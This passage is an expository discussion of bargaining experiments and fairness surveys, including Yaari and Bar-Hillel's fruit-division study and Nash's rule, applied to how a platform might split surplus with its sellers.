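These players also gave little weight to no-deal payoffs. Players who would get 10 more hens without a deal received only about 1 more hen in most tasks, and about 3 more in tasks where an equal split would have left someone worse off than no deal. Nash's rule would usually have given them 5 more. A false claim about a no-deal payoff would therefore gain a participant much more on a platform that applied the formula strictly than in ordinary haggling.

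### Which divisions people call just

Laboratory bargainers want money for themselves, so their agreements mix fairness with self-interest. Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked people with no stake in the outcome, mostly applicants to the Hebrew University, to choose the most just division of the grapefruit and avocados. Jones's figure stayed at 100 per grapefruit, while Smith's figure for either fruit varied between groups. For some groups the figures were milligrammes of the vitamin, and for others they were the prices in cents that the men would pay.

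| Version | Chose the division that makes the two totals equal | Chose Nash's division |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamins, Smith gets 50 | 82% | 2% |
| Vitamins, Smith gets 20 | 82% | 3% |
| Vitamins, Smith gets 9.1 | 38% | 12% |
| Prices, Smith pays 50 | 28% | 35% |
| Prices, Smith pays 20 | 6% | 47% |

Nash's division is the same in every row, but respondents wanted to compensate Smith for a poor metabolism, up to a point, and not for a weak liking for fruit. The KS rule describes their views no better. It also gives the same division in every row, with 8 grapefruit for Jones, which only 7% of respondents chose in the second version.

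Yaari and Bar-Hillel then changed the problem so that Jones needed vitamins from both fruits and Smith needed only the one in avocados. The feasible set was the same as in the first row, and the problem still concerned need. This time 37% chose equal totals and 38% chose Nash's point. One option was missing from this version by mistake, but that is unlikely to explain so large a change. The change is direct evidence against any rule that depends only on the diagram of payoffs.

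Respondents had five minutes to answer the question at the end of a university entrance examination, and nobody's share depended on the answer. Economists and graduate students gave similar answers to the first version, so the result does not seem to come from misunderstanding the problem.

Sellers also work for what they earn, unlike Jones and Smith. Schokkaert and Overlaet (1989), in *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice*, used similar questionnaires about people who produce something together. Their respondents saw differences in effort as the main justification for unequal incomes, but disagreed strongly about whether innate ability should earn people more. They also seemed to judge the sharing of a surplus differently from the sharing of costs. Nash's rule treats a cost and a lost gain of the same size alike, and it reimburses the cost of effort without rewarding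 it. Participants may therefore find its result unfair even if every figure is correct.

### From two students to thousands of sellers

The preference for equal money has appeared in face-to-face talks, anonymous chats and several countries, but it is less clear what equal money would mean between a platform and its many participants. If a platform and 999 sellers share a surplus of 100,000, an equal split could give the platform 50,000, or it could give 100 to every party, including the platform. When two students divide a dollar, both meanings give the same split, so their behaviour doesn't show whether a platform should use the two-sided or the per-participant solution.

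Bargaining power in these experiments also differs from that on a platform, because either player could destroy the whole gain by refusing a deal. In the free-form test, 64% of failed talks involved a weaker player who would not accept less than the partner, even though the partner had offered more than the no-deal payoff. The threat of refusal can push agreements towards equality. A platform loses almost nothing when one seller among thousands walks away, so the laboratory results probably overstate how much it would concede. They are better evidence of what sellers would resent. And since people compare only what they can see, the terms that a platform publishes may shape opinions more than the split itself. A seller who sees a 30% commission may think that the platform keeps 30% of the gains, when after costs it could be keeping far more or far less.

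Numerical records make misreporting by individual participants easier to control. The platform can calculate each seller's no-deal payoff from the records of similar sellers, so that no seller's claim affects their own payment. This method is inaccurate for unusual sellers, and it fails if many sellers inflate their figures together. The platform's costs and outside earnings can't be checked against a comparable group, so sellers have to rely on an auditor with access to its accounts.
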